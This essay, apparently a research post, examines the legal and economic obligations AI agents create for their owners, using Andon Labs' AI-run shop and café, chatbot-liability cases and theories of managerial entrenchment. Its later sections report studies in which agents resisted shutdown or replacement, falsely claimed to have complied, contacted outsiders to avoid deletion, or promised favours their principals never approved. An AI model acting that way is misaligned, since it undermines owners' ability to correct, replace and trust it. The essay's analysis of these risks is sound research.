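Andon Labs decided in advance to take on these obligations. In its launch post, it promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Andon Market is therefore a clear case of a principal owing wages to people chosen by its AI agent, Luna. No worker there has had to prove that Luna could legally bind an unwilling employer, and the shop's records can't show how a court would rule on that question.

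The Next Web reports that two doctors tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline, and that the employee on duty couldn't take any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. The incident gives some idea of what happens when an agent stops and its staff remain. Employees on shift still earn their wages while the agent is offline. An owner who ends an agent's mandate should give the staff new instructions and a way to take money the same day.

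The shop was still open in September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found about $60,000 left of the $100,000, with revenue far below the cost of running the AI. At least one of the original staff still worked there. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8, so it isn't clear whether Andon Labs has changed the model.

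More than two years of the lease remain. If Andon Labs left early and the landlord ended the lease, California law would normally let the landlord claim the remaining rent, minus whatever Andon Labs proved the landlord could reasonably have avoided losing, for instance by finding a new tenant. On a busy shopping street, the avoidable part might be most of the remaining rent.

### Baristas in Stockholm

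At Andon Labs' Stockholm café, the agent Mona advertised for baristas, screened CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* points out that the café's website gives the operating company as Vectorview AB, so Vectorview is presumably the baristas' employer. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities. That is reassuring about the baristas' working conditions, but it doesn't show whether a company must honour an agent's job offers.

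Mona has been as lenient as Luna. In an earlier review of both businesses, TechFeed reports, Andon Labs found that the two agents had approved all 26 requests for time off and had not issued a single warning for 27 unexcused late arrivals. (The Next Web, by contrast, describes Luna giving one worker months of warnings and extra training before the dismissal.)

Such leniency is riskier under Swedish law, which generally bars an employer from dismissing someone solely for conduct it has known about for more than two months. If Mona recorded a barista's lateness in May and then forgot about it, the company might not be able to dismiss the barista for that lateness alone in August. A court would first have to decide whether the company knew what was in Mona's records, and *Quoine* raised the same problem of attributing knowledge with trading programs.

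By May the café had less than $5,000 left of its original budget, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). It was still open in November but selling very little. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista there, told Brooks in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* that "all the workers are pretty much safe" from AI and that middle managers had more to fear. If the company replaced Mona with a human manager, the baristas' contracts would continue. If it closed the café, the lack of work would be an objective reason to dismiss them, and the company would owe those with permanent jobs at least a month's notice.

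## Public statements and promises

The agent's other two commitments from day 20 were a lifetime repair guarantee for the shop's customers and a promise to sponsor a school. Nobody outside the shop has signed anything, so what the shop owes depends on the kind of statement the agent made and on what people did after reading it.

### Four ways a statement can bind

An offer to the public becomes a contract when somebody accepts it. The standard example is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), decided by the England and Wales Court of Appeal. The company sold an inhaler filled with carbolic acid, called a smoke ball. During an influenza epidemic, it advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught the disease after using the ball three times a day for two weeks. Louisa Carlill followed the directions, fell ill and sued.

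The company argued that the advertisement was mere sales talk, but the judges held that readers could take the promise seriously because the company had also advertised that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. The company had made its offer to everyone, but its contract was only with those who met the condition. Carlill accepted by using the ball as directed, and didn't have to tell the company that she accepted. A contract also normally requires each side to give something, and the trouble of using the ball for two weeks counted. Most advertisements are not offers. A bookseller who advertises a stock of books, for example, is only inviting people to make offers.

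Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, courts enforce some promises because the other person relied on them, even though that person gave nothing in return. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance* makes a promise binding if the speaker should reasonably have expected it to make someone act or hold back, it did so, and "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement". A court may limit the remedy, for example to what the person spent. John Grouse won his claim over a withdrawn job offer under this doctrine. English law is narrower. A debtor can use the doctrine against a creditor who promised to accept less, but someone who was promised a gift generally can't use it to claim the gift.

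A false statement of fact leads to a different sort of claim than a broken promise does. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a drill is waterproof, the customer usually has to show that the shop was careless or dishonest, and that they lost money by believing the statement.

Other statements have no legal force at all, but the speaker will lose goodwill by going back on them.

### Sorting the guarantee and the sponsorship

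The guarantee is the closer of the two to the smoke ball advertisement. A customer who reads it and then buys a kettle has a contract with the shop that includes the guarantee. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes a free guarantee on goods contractually binding in any case. People who bought their kettles before day 20 have a weaker claim, because they had already paid when the agent made the promise. An American customer in that position might still succeed by showing that they relied on the promise, for instance by turning down repair insurance.

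The length of a "lifetime" guarantee is less clear. In *Carlill*, Lord Justice Lindley preferred to read the advertisement as covering a reasonable time after someone had used the ball, while Lord Justice Bowen thought it covered only the period of use. Lindley refused to read it as protection for the rest of the user's life because no reasonable person would understand it that way. The shop can't make that argument as easily because it used the word "lifetime", but that could mean the lifetime of the kettle, the customer or the shop. The US Federal Trade Commission's guides tell advertisers to state which one they mean, and an agent that doesn't do so leaves its principal with an obligation of unknown length.

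How the sponsorship binds the shop depends mostly on the school.

| What happened by day 30 | Likely basis for a claim | What the shop probably owes |
|---|---|---|
| The school agreed to print the shop's name on its shirts for $1,000 | Contract | $1,000, less any cost the school avoids |
| The school ordered $400 of shirts with the shop's name, trusting the promise | Reliance, in the United States | Up to $400, if the school can't use the shirts |
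| The agent wrote that the owner had already set the money aside, and the school spent $400 | False statement | Up to $400, if the agent's claim was careless |
| The school thanked the shop in its newsletter and did nothing else | Usually none | Nothing in law, but the parents have read the newsletter |

The last row has an exception for charitable subscriptions, which are promised donations to a good cause. Under the second part of section 90 of the Restatement, they bind without proof that anyone relied on them. Some American courts follow this rule, while others still look for reliance or for something given in return. The Restatement's commentary treats reliance as relevant to whether breaking the promise would be unjust, which makes the exception hard to apply. The shop could also argue that a sponsorship is advertising, not charity, and that its promise named no amount for a court to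 enforce.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on a false statement by a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that correctly stated that the airline didn't accept applications after travel.

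Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98, and five days later a ticket back for C$845.38. An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but had apparently not said when to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November. In February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

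Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline's defence based on its contract terms also failed because it didn't produce the terms.

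The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees. (It seems to have added up the two fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt C$10.)

The tribunal based its award on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on to their loss. It didn't hold that the chatbot had made a contract for Air Canada or that the airline had to honour a promise. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could therefore argue that it had taken reasonable care, which would not be a defence to a contract claim. The difference hardly affected the sum here. The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, but it awarded the gap between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which Moffatt would also have received if the chatbot had been right.

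### A discount code, a wager and two doctors

A customer of a small British shop had a weaker case than Moffatt. JOST recounts the story from the shop owner's February 2026 Reddit post. The customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, until the chatbot produced a code for 80% off. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code wasn't valid.

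JOST argues that apparent authority should bind businesses to such promises, because they choose the chatbot and can supervise it, while customers can't tell which offers the business has approved. This is persuasive for a customer who asks about a discount and gets a plausible answer, but much less so for one who has bargained a chatbot up to an 80% discount and then seen the checkout refuse the code, since that customer had good reason to ask a human. No court considered the dispute, and the only account of it is the owner's.

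A Chinese court has ruled on a promise made by an AI system. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that a man named Liang was looking up a university for his sibling when a chatbot gave him wrong information about the campus. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the error, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025. Neither side appealed.

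The court gave several reasons why the offer wasn't the company's, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the legal newspaper 浙江法治报. An AI system isn't a person in Chinese law, so it can't be the company's agent or even its messenger. The company hadn't used the model to set or convey any promise of its own, and had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model wrote. Liang also couldn't reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer. His separate claim over the wrong information failed because the company had displayed clear warnings and used common methods to improve accuracy, and because he couldn't prove any loss. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) notes that the full judgment wasn't public.

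The first of these reasons would help any principal in China, but the others apply poorly to the shop. Liang was using a general chatbot to look things up, and nobody expects such a product to make financial commitments for its maker. The shop's owner, by contrast, set up an agent to deal with customers in the shop's name. A repair guarantee on the shop's website is the kind of statement an owner would use such an agent to publish.

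A German court was stricter in May 2026, though the case concerned a false statement, not a promise. The website chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, falsely told users that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its training texts contained no such error. The court replied that the chatbot was a technical tool under the company's control.

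The main evidence that Aesthetify controlled its chatbot was that the company had fixed it. After a warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and brought it back with a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. That solved the problem but didn't end the case, because the company had refused to sign an undertaking not to repeat the claims. The court ordered it not to repeat them, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and allowed an appeal. So if the shop's owner ends the agent's mandate, that might not end a complaint about what the agent published.

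DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June. The law firm sees the Canadian and German rulings as a possible trend towards holding companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what their chatbots tell customers. But the Canadian tribunal expressly found that Air Canada had been careless, so its decision gives that reading only limited support.

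### Withdrawing a public promise

An owner who dislikes the guarantee on day 30 can stop offering it to new customers. In the US Supreme Court case *Shuey, Executor, v. United States* (1875), the government had offered in April 1865 to pay $25,000 for the capture of John Surratt, an alleged accomplice in President Lincoln's murder, and "liberal rewards" for information. In November the president published an order revoking the $25,000 offer. Five months later Henry Ste. Marie, who was serving with Surratt in the pope's army, recognised him and told the American minister in Rome. Neither Ste. Marie nor the minister knew that the offer had been revoked. The government paid Ste. Marie $10,000, and he sued for the rest.

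He lost, partly because he had only supplied information and other people had made the arrest. The court added that the government had withdrawn the offer before he did anything to earn it, through the same channel and with the same publicity. It didn't matter that he was unaware of the withdrawal, because someone who learns of an offer from a public notice should know that another public notice can revoke it.

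The shop's owner should therefore post the withdrawal wherever the agent posted the guarantee, at least as prominently. Deleting the page without notice is riskier, because a customer who saved a copy could say that the shop never announced a change. The owner also needs to know everywhere the agent posted the guarantee, because one that is removed from the shop's website but remains on its marketplace page is still on offer there.

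Customers who bought while the guarantee was on offer keep their rights, since an offer can't be revoked once someone has accepted it. Suppose the shop sells ten covered items a day, 2% of them come back each year, and a repair costs $30. In the ten days before the review, the shop has sold 100 items and can expect repairs to cost about $60 a year for as long as the guarantee lasts. If the owner leaves the guarantee up for a full year, the shop will have sold 3,650 items, and the expected cost rises to $2,190 a year. Withdrawing the guarantee early avoids most of that cost, but the first 100 customers would have to agree to any change in their terms, perhaps in return for a voucher.

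Consumer-protection law also makes it harder to apply a new policy to existing customers, because a regulator can act even when no customer sues. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share its customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy. The commission considered it unfair to apply the new policy to information that people had provided under the old one.

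Under the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent's conduct as it would be for an employee's, even if another company supplies the agent. Any offer must be genuine, and an agent that handles refunds must follow the business's own terms, such as a returns period longer than the law requires. The authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. It advises businesses to have someone with suitable experience regularly review marketing that an AI agent produces. In the shop, such a review on day 21 would have caught the guarantee after one day's sales.

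### Promises that only reputation enforces

A dealer may pay even when no court has ordered it to. Quinn, a chatbot at a BMW dealership in Toronto, offered a customer named Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for his car. It had mistaken the amount he still owed on his loan for the price the dealership was willing to pay. The dealership withdrew the offer, according to OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026). After a CBC News reporter got in touch, the dealership reinstated the offer, and its sales manager explained that it wanted to "do right" by the customer, according to The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay 5000 extra for used X3*.

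In political science, an audience cost is the loss a speaker suffers by publicly going back on a commitment. James Fearon developed the idea in a 1994 article on international crises. In his model, two governments in a confrontation can each attack, back down or escalate further in public. A leader who backs down suffers a political loss at home, which is greater the longer the public confrontation has lasted. A public threat is therefore more believable than a private one, because the leader would lose more by retreating.

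Customers similarly believe a shop's guarantee because they expect the shop to avoid the embarrassment of breaking it. But the leaders Fearon describes choose to stake their own reputations and gain credibility in return, whereas the shop's agent staked the owner's reputation without asking. If the owner never wanted to make the commitment, that credibility is worth little to them, and backing out does the owner more harm as more people read the promise.

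In a survey experiment, Michael Tomz (2007) found that Americans disapproved more of a hypothetical president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out of the crisis. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that the disapproval was weaker when the president cited new information as the reason for backing down. An owner who explains that an AI agent made a promise without permission might likewise be forgiven, at least the first time. But voters' reactions to a military crisis are a poor guide to how a shop's customers would react, and people may react badly to a business that blames its software.

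The owner can at least compare rough figures. If the sponsorship would cost $500, and breaking the promise would drive away five regular customers who each bring in $10 of profit a month, the shop would save $500 but lose $600 in profit in the first year. Five customers may be a low estimate in a small town where every parent at the school has heard about the sponsorship.

### Whether the owner is morally bound

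Even if the school can't sue and nobody would hear about a broken promise, the owner might still wonder whether they owe the school something. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that promises bind because one person knowingly assures another. His main principle applies when you intentionally lead someone to expect that you will do something, you know they want to be sure of it, you aim to make them sure, and you both understand this. You must then do it unless they release you or you have a special justification.

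An owner who never saw the agent's letter doesn't meet these conditions, because they weren't trying to assure the school of anything. The agent wrote the letter, but it isn't clear that software has aims in the sense Scanlon's principle requires. Even if it does, the principle would place the obligation on the agent, which can't pay for the school's shirts.

The school still has a case under Scanlon's approach. The owner knowingly gave one general assurance by letting the agent write from the shop's address so that people would treat its messages as the shop's word. Someone who hands out signed blank cheques can't complain that they never saw the amounts. The comparison works best for the kinds of promises the owner could expect, such as a repair guarantee, and poorly for a promise to pay for a new gymnasium.

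Scanlon also defends weaker duties that don't depend on a promise. People should take care not to create false expectations that will cause others serious losses. Anyone who carelessly creates one must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, such as warning the other person, compensating them or doing what they expected. An owner who let the agent write to anybody without checks might therefore owe the school the $400 it spent on shirts, but not the whole sponsorship.

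Other philosophers, among them Joseph Raz and David Owens, hold that a promise binds because the speaker has chosen to take on an obligation and has communicated that choice. If so, a promise the owner never saw or permitted doesn't bind the owner, and the school could complain of carelessness but not of a broken promise. This view has the advantage of explaining why a promise can bind when nobody has relied on it. However, an absent owner can still be bound if they agreed in advance to stand by what the agent promises. Telling the agent to spend up to $500 on supporting local schools counts as such an agreement, but telling it only to keep the shelves full does not.

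The two views differ most when a careful owner's agent makes an unexpected promise. Whether the owner is bound then depends on whether inviting people to trust a channel counts as giving one's word. For ordinary business promises it probably does, since the owner profits from customers who don't check each message. The argument is weaker for the sponsorship, because a school can easily ask to speak to the owner before it relies on the money.

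The owner's position changes on day 30, when they read the letter. If they say nothing and the school then orders its shirts, they will have knowingly left the school with a false expectation, which is wrong on either view. The owner should therefore write to the school that day. If the school hasn't spent anything yet, it may well agree to release the shop from the promise.

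## How obligations weigh on the choice to end a mandate

By day 30 the owner can roughly estimate what each of the agent's commitments will cost, but still has to decide whether to end the agent's mandate. The shop will owe the $72,000 promised to a supplier and an employee whoever manages it next month, so that cost is no reason to prefer either choice, even if it may make this seem a bad time for a change.

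Good Morning America reported that Andon Market's rent was about $7,500 a month, which comes to about $270,000 over the three-year lease. At the time, Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and brought in $2,000 of revenue. Andon Labs would still owe the rent if it replaced Luna with a human manager, so the lease is not a reason to keep Luna. It matters only if Andon Labs is thinking of closing the shop.

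### The added cost of ending

The owner needs to know the added cost of ending, which is how much more the existing obligations cost if the owner ends the agent's mandate than if they renew it. The cost of an obligation here means what the owner loses compared with being free of it. The owner should keep the agent only if:

(value with the agent − cost of obligations with it) > (value without the agent − cost of obligations without it)

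"Value" is what the shop would earn if it had no earlier obligations.

This example covers the next 24 months and counts only the supply contract. Suppose the shop loses $200 a month under the agent after paying for supplies, or $4,800 in all. The contract adds nothing to this loss, because an open shop would buy the same supplies at the same price anyway. If the owner closes the shop, the trading losses stop, but the supplier can claim $7,200 in damages, assuming that neither side can sell the goods elsewhere. Closing would cost nothing without the contract, but the contract makes it $2,400 cheaper to renew the loss-making agent than to close the shop.

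The shop hasn't paid for any deliveries yet, and the owner can still avoid paying the $7,200 by staying open. An owner who renews for this reason therefore isn't committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which is carrying on because of money already spent.

Later reviews lead to the same decision. Each month reduces the remaining losses by $200 and the damages by $300. After ten months, staying open costs another $2,800 and closing costs $4,200. An owner who reviews the agent every month and calculates correctly will renew it until the contract runs out.

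The contract makes keeping a poor agent cheaper than closing the shop, but only while the shop loses less than $300 a month. If it lost more, closing would be cheaper despite the damages. The result also depends on how much the supplier could get by reselling the goods. If it could resell each month's goods for $900, the damages would fall to $2,400 and the owner should close.

A break fee of $3,000 would also make closing cheaper than renewing, but only for the first nine months. By then the remaining losses have fallen to $3,000, the same as the fee, and after that carrying on costs the owner less. An owner who has a break clause and doubts about the agent therefore has reason to decide soon.

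### Replacing the agent or closing the shop

So far the owner has compared renewing the agent with closing the shop. They could also keep the shop and change its manager. Suppose the shop would lose only $2,400 over the 24 months under a human manager, after paying for supplies and the manager's wages.

| Choice on day 30 | Loss with no supply contract | Loss with the contract and no break fee | Loss with a $3,000 break fee |
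|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the agent | $4,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Hire the human manager | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Close the shop | $0 | $7,200 | $3,000 |

Under the contract, the human manager is the best choice with or without a break fee. The manager takes over the same deliveries at the same price, so the contract adds no cost to replacing the agent and gives the owner no reason to keep it. The contract does give the owner a reason to keep the shop open.

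Most of the agent's other commitments can also be kept under a different manager. The assistant can work for any manager, and the shop can still honour the repair guarantee. An owner who doesn't separate replacing the agent from closing the shop when considering whether to end the mandate may decide that closing costs too much, and renew an agent they could have replaced quite cheaply.

### What makes an agent costly to replace

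Replacing an agent sometimes costs more than it does in the example, where the human manager's advantage is $2,400. If the handover cost rose by more than that, renewal would again be the better choice.

Knowledge that only the agent holds may weigh on the choice to end its mandate. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent partway through 75 software tasks and had other agents take over. Some successors received only the files, and others also got the first agent's log or notes on its work. The log or notes cut the median number of steps by 20% to 59%, depending on the model and the format. Successors without them needed the most steps when the first agent had seen a test fail and started a repair, because the files didn't show what it had tried or why.

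The tasks involved no outsiders, but a half-finished negotiation with a supplier is similar. An order confirmation shows the final price but not the discounts the supplier has already refused. If a new manager paid $25 an hour needed 100 hours to piece together what the old agent knew, the handover would cost $2,500, which exceeds the $2,400 advantage.

Promises can depend on the agent in the same way. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that agents make to their users, calls a promise "anchored" if the agent immediately calls a tool that will help keep it, such as a scheduler. Anchoring is normally a good sign, but suppose the shop's agent promises a customer a free service check every spring and stores the reminders in its own account. If the owner closes that account, the reminders stop, but the customer still expects the checks.

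An owner's investment in supervision can have the same effect. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) gives the example of an AI audit assistant that becomes more valuable when a firm ties it to the firm's own evidence standards, review history and sign-off procedures. Those procedures may then be worth less with a different assistant.

Replacing an agent is also harder if outsiders will deal only with that agent. Unlike a human manager, software can't take valuable contacts along to its next job, and if the provider lets the owner keep the mailbox and the records, a successor can often carry on under the same name. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a more formal solution, a legal entity called an "A-corp" that would hold an AI agent's property and contracts. Third parties would deal with the A-corp, and its commitments would outlast any particular copy of the software.

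Finally, a contract term can depend on the agent's continued service. If a supplier gives the shop $150 a month off for as long as the shop orders through one provider's agent, replacing that agent costs the shop $3,600 over 24 months. The owner can find such a term by reading the contract.

### Managers who make themselves hard to replace

Economists have studied the same problem in human managers. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, argue that managers spend their company's money in ways that make the company depend on them. One of their examples is a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can follow.

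In their model, a company invests an amount I, at a price of p per unit, in a line of business that suits its manager. The company is then worth a × B(I) − p × I, where a is the manager's ability and B(I) rises with investment, but more and more slowly. Once the company has spent the money, replacing the manager with someone of lower ability r would cost it (a − r) × B(I), which grows as I rises.

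Shareholders do best if the company stops investing when one more dollar would bring in only one dollar. At that point, a little more investment hardly changes the company's value, but it still increases the manager's advantage over any replacement. The manager's pay depends on that advantage, so the manager keeps investing. The directors may realise later that the company spent too much. By then the money is gone, so they sensibly consider only who can run the business best now, and that is the manager who overspent.

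Contracts can work in the same way. Shleifer and Vishny mention loans that fall due if the management changes, but they expect directors to notice and limit such terms. Unwritten understandings that rest on the manager's personal reputation are harder to control. They report that the film director Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left.

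They also say that hiring workers does little to entrench a manager, because a successor can easily dismiss the workers. The shop's assistant is harder to dismiss, but would be just as useful to a human manager.

A later article, *Managerial Entrenchment, Reputation Building and the Optimality of Short-Term Projects*, reaches a different conclusion about project length. In its model, managers use long-term projects to build a reputation and short-term ones to entrench themselves. The length of a commitment is therefore a poor guide to whether it protects the manager. A better guide is how much worse the commitment would turn out under another manager.

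### Governments that leave debts to their successors

A government that expects to lose power can limit what the next government does, though it can't easily stay in office by signing contracts. In *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989), a conservative government knows that a government in favour of more public spending will replace it. It cuts taxes and borrows, which leaves its successor with debts to repay and less to spend. Spending ends up between the levels the two governments would have chosen. The borrowing also distorts taxes, which are too low now and too high later. The conservatives borrow more than they otherwise would only if they are "stubborn", meaning roughly that they care more about the level of spending than about this distortion.

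In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy*, Alesina and Tabellini (1987, published in final form in 1990) model two parties that disagree about what to spend money on. The party in office borrows to spend on its own priority, such as defence. When the debt comes due, the government has to raise taxes and cut spending. If the other party is then in power, the cuts fall on spending the first party never wanted. The less likely a party is to win the next election, the less weight it gives to those future cuts, and the more it borrows. In the same model, a government certain of staying in office would settle at zero debt.

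Alesina and Tabellini expect both left-wing and right-wing governments to borrow more when they are likely to lose the next election. Persson and Svensson expect a left-wing government, which likes to spend, to pay off debt instead so that its successor will spend more. Pettersson Lidbom tested this in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* (2000), using data on 277 Swedish municipalities from 1974 to 1994. Right-wing governments certain to lose had 15% more debt than if they had been certain to win, and left-wing governments had 11% less, as Persson and Svensson would predict. The test relies on how often control of each municipality changed, so some other lasting difference between the municipalities could explain part of the result. Four earlier studies had found no systematic evidence of such behaviour.

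### Which assumptions fit an AI agent

Both theories assume that someone makes lasting commitments of another party's resources, as the shop's agent does. Alesina and Tabellini also assume that every government honours its predecessors' debts. The shop's owner is less tightly bound, because they can get out of a commitment by paying damages or a break fee.

Shleifer and Vishny's assumption that a replacement would do worse fits some agents better than others. If the owner can start a fresh copy of the same model with the same records, the agent and its copy have the same ability, so a − r is zero and no investment can create a difference between them. The difference returns if the records are missing or the provider won't release them.

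The assumption about pay doesn't fit the software, which earns nothing, but it could fit the provider. A provider who knows that a shop would lose $3,600 by switching can raise the shop's subscription price by a little less than that.

The theories also assume that managers and governments want something for themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) maintains that an AI agent has no interests of its own and so lacks the usual reason employees act against their employers. But it points out that an agent can still go wrong because its instructions are incomplete. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them without solving the problems.

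An agent with no wish to stay can still make itself, or the shop, costly to give up. Suppose the owner tells it to keep down the cost of supplies in its first month, and a supplier offers one free monthly delivery in return for a 24-month contract. The agent accepts because its instructions cover only the free delivery, not the 23 that follow. It is much like the government Alesina and Tabellini describe, which ignores costs that will probably fall in somebody else's term.

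Reviews can favour agents that make lasting commitments, even if no agent makes them to survive a review. For example, a company might have 20 shops, each run by its own agent and each losing $200 a month. Ten agents have signed 24-month supply contracts like the one in the example, and ten buy from month to month. If the company compares only the cost of renewing with the cost of closing, it will renew the first ten agents and close the other ten shops, so every remaining agent will have a long contract. If it then copies those agents' instructions into new shops, the habit spreads. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody appears to have measured it in practice.

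### The case for lasting commitments

A long contract may still be worth signing even if it is expensive to end. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments built on a manager's strengths probably benefit shareholders, and that a trusted manager's unwritten promises can help a company keep good workers and suppliers.

Suppose the supplier charges $1,000 a month on a 24-month contract but $1,100 from month to month. If the trial succeeds, the long contract saves the shop $2,400. If the trial fails as in the example, and the owner has no better manager available, the long contract costs $4,800, because the owner carries on at a loss when they could otherwise have closed at no cost. On average, the long contract saves money if the chance of failure is below one in three. With the $3,000 break fee, it saves money on average if that chance is below about 44%.

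A principal who can always walk away is a poor partner for anyone who has to give something up first, so more than price is at stake. *Redrawing the AI Map* cites the economist Oliver Williamson's point that investing in a particular relationship is risky when the return depends on the other party. A baker who would need a $2,000 machine to make the shop's own loaf won't buy it if the shop can leave after 30 days.

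This is a good argument for letting a shop make long commitments, but a weaker defence of an agent that makes them during a trial without asking the owner. The owner set up the trial because they thought the agent could fail, and only they can say how likely that seemed. The baker also doesn't need a promise that the agent will stay, because a two-year order from the shop protects the baker's investment in the machine just as well if a human manager takes over in month two.

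### Experiments on persistence and shutdown

If an agent manages its own earlier commitments, the owner also needs to know whether it will drop a bad one. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, asked OpenAI's o4-mini model to divide $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had received an earlier investment. When that division had done badly, the model gave it an average of about $4.7 million if the model itself had made the earlier investment, and $5.2 million if a predecessor had. In the original experiment, people tended to give the failing division more when they had made the earlier investment themselves.

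The model did much worse in other settings. When two copies decided together as equals, they raised their commitment to the failing choice in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other advised. In another version, the prompt told the model it was an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades and whose job and stock options were at risk. The model gave that division 69% of the money on average. Few owners would write such a prompt, but letting two agents decide together might be common.

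Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B under any condition. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, did find persistence in newer models on a search task. They gave each agent either a record of ten failed searches or a record of similar length on unrelated matters. The failed searches made eight of nine models less likely to change their approach. The drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points for seven of them and 64 points for the eighth.

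Describing the failed searches in the record as another assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference. A replacement that reads its predecessor's log might therefore persist with the same failed approaches. This is a reason for some caution about handing over a full log, although successor agents in KC and Budathoki's study solved 6 to 15 percentage points more of their tasks with the log than with the files alone.

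Some agents keep following a plan because they stop checking it. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 analyzed a simulated company's position at the start, never revisited the analysis, and let the company run out of cash. An agent like that would miss cancellation deadlines. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game in which players choose one kind of sea animal to fill a net and should sometimes abandon their first choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 10 of 40 runs.

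Other experiments test agents that face shutdown or replacement. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where the outcome a simulated principal needed was bad for the agent, such as handing work to a replacement or accepting deletion. The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse that outcome in 26.4% of episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 43% of these cases, the agent seemed to comply in conversation, but the tool records showed that it never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

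The scenarios varied eight pressures, including how likely the work was to fail without the agent, but none was an obligation to an outsider. At a real review, an agent could argue for its own renewal without saying anything false. For example, the shop's agent could tell the owner that closing would cost $7,200 and leave out the human manager. The types of decision Zhang and colleagues studied included requests for an agent to judge or advise on itself. Their results are a good reason for the owner to do this calculation without the agent.

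An agent called Cass turned to outsiders when it faced deletion. The mathematician Hannah Fry and her collaborators had given it email, social media and a payment card, and it had opened an online mug shop. They then told it they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor about its deadline and pitched its mug to the Science Museum in London. It sold nothing, so these efforts created no lasting obligation.

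*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) comes closer to studying obligations, though it doesn't involve a shutdown. Its agents negotiated over which employee would take which task in a simulated company. To get the task they wanted, some offered the other side a favour, such as help with a review, that their own employee had never approved but would have to carry out.

None of these experiments measures what an agent has committed its principal to by the time of a review, or how those commitments affect the principal's decision. A direct test could put agents in charge of identical simulated shops, tell only half of the agents about a review on day 30, and compare what it would cost that day to close each shop or hand it to a new manager.

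## Limiting what an agent can commit past its review date

On day 1, the shop's owner can limit what the agent is able to sign, but by day 30 they can only choose among the commitments it has already made. A shutdown timer like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec wouldn't set such a limit, and banning every commitment that lasts past day 30 would go too far. Governments and companies have long had this problem with officials and managers, and an owner can adapt several of their rules to software.

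### Contracts that lapse unless the principal renews them

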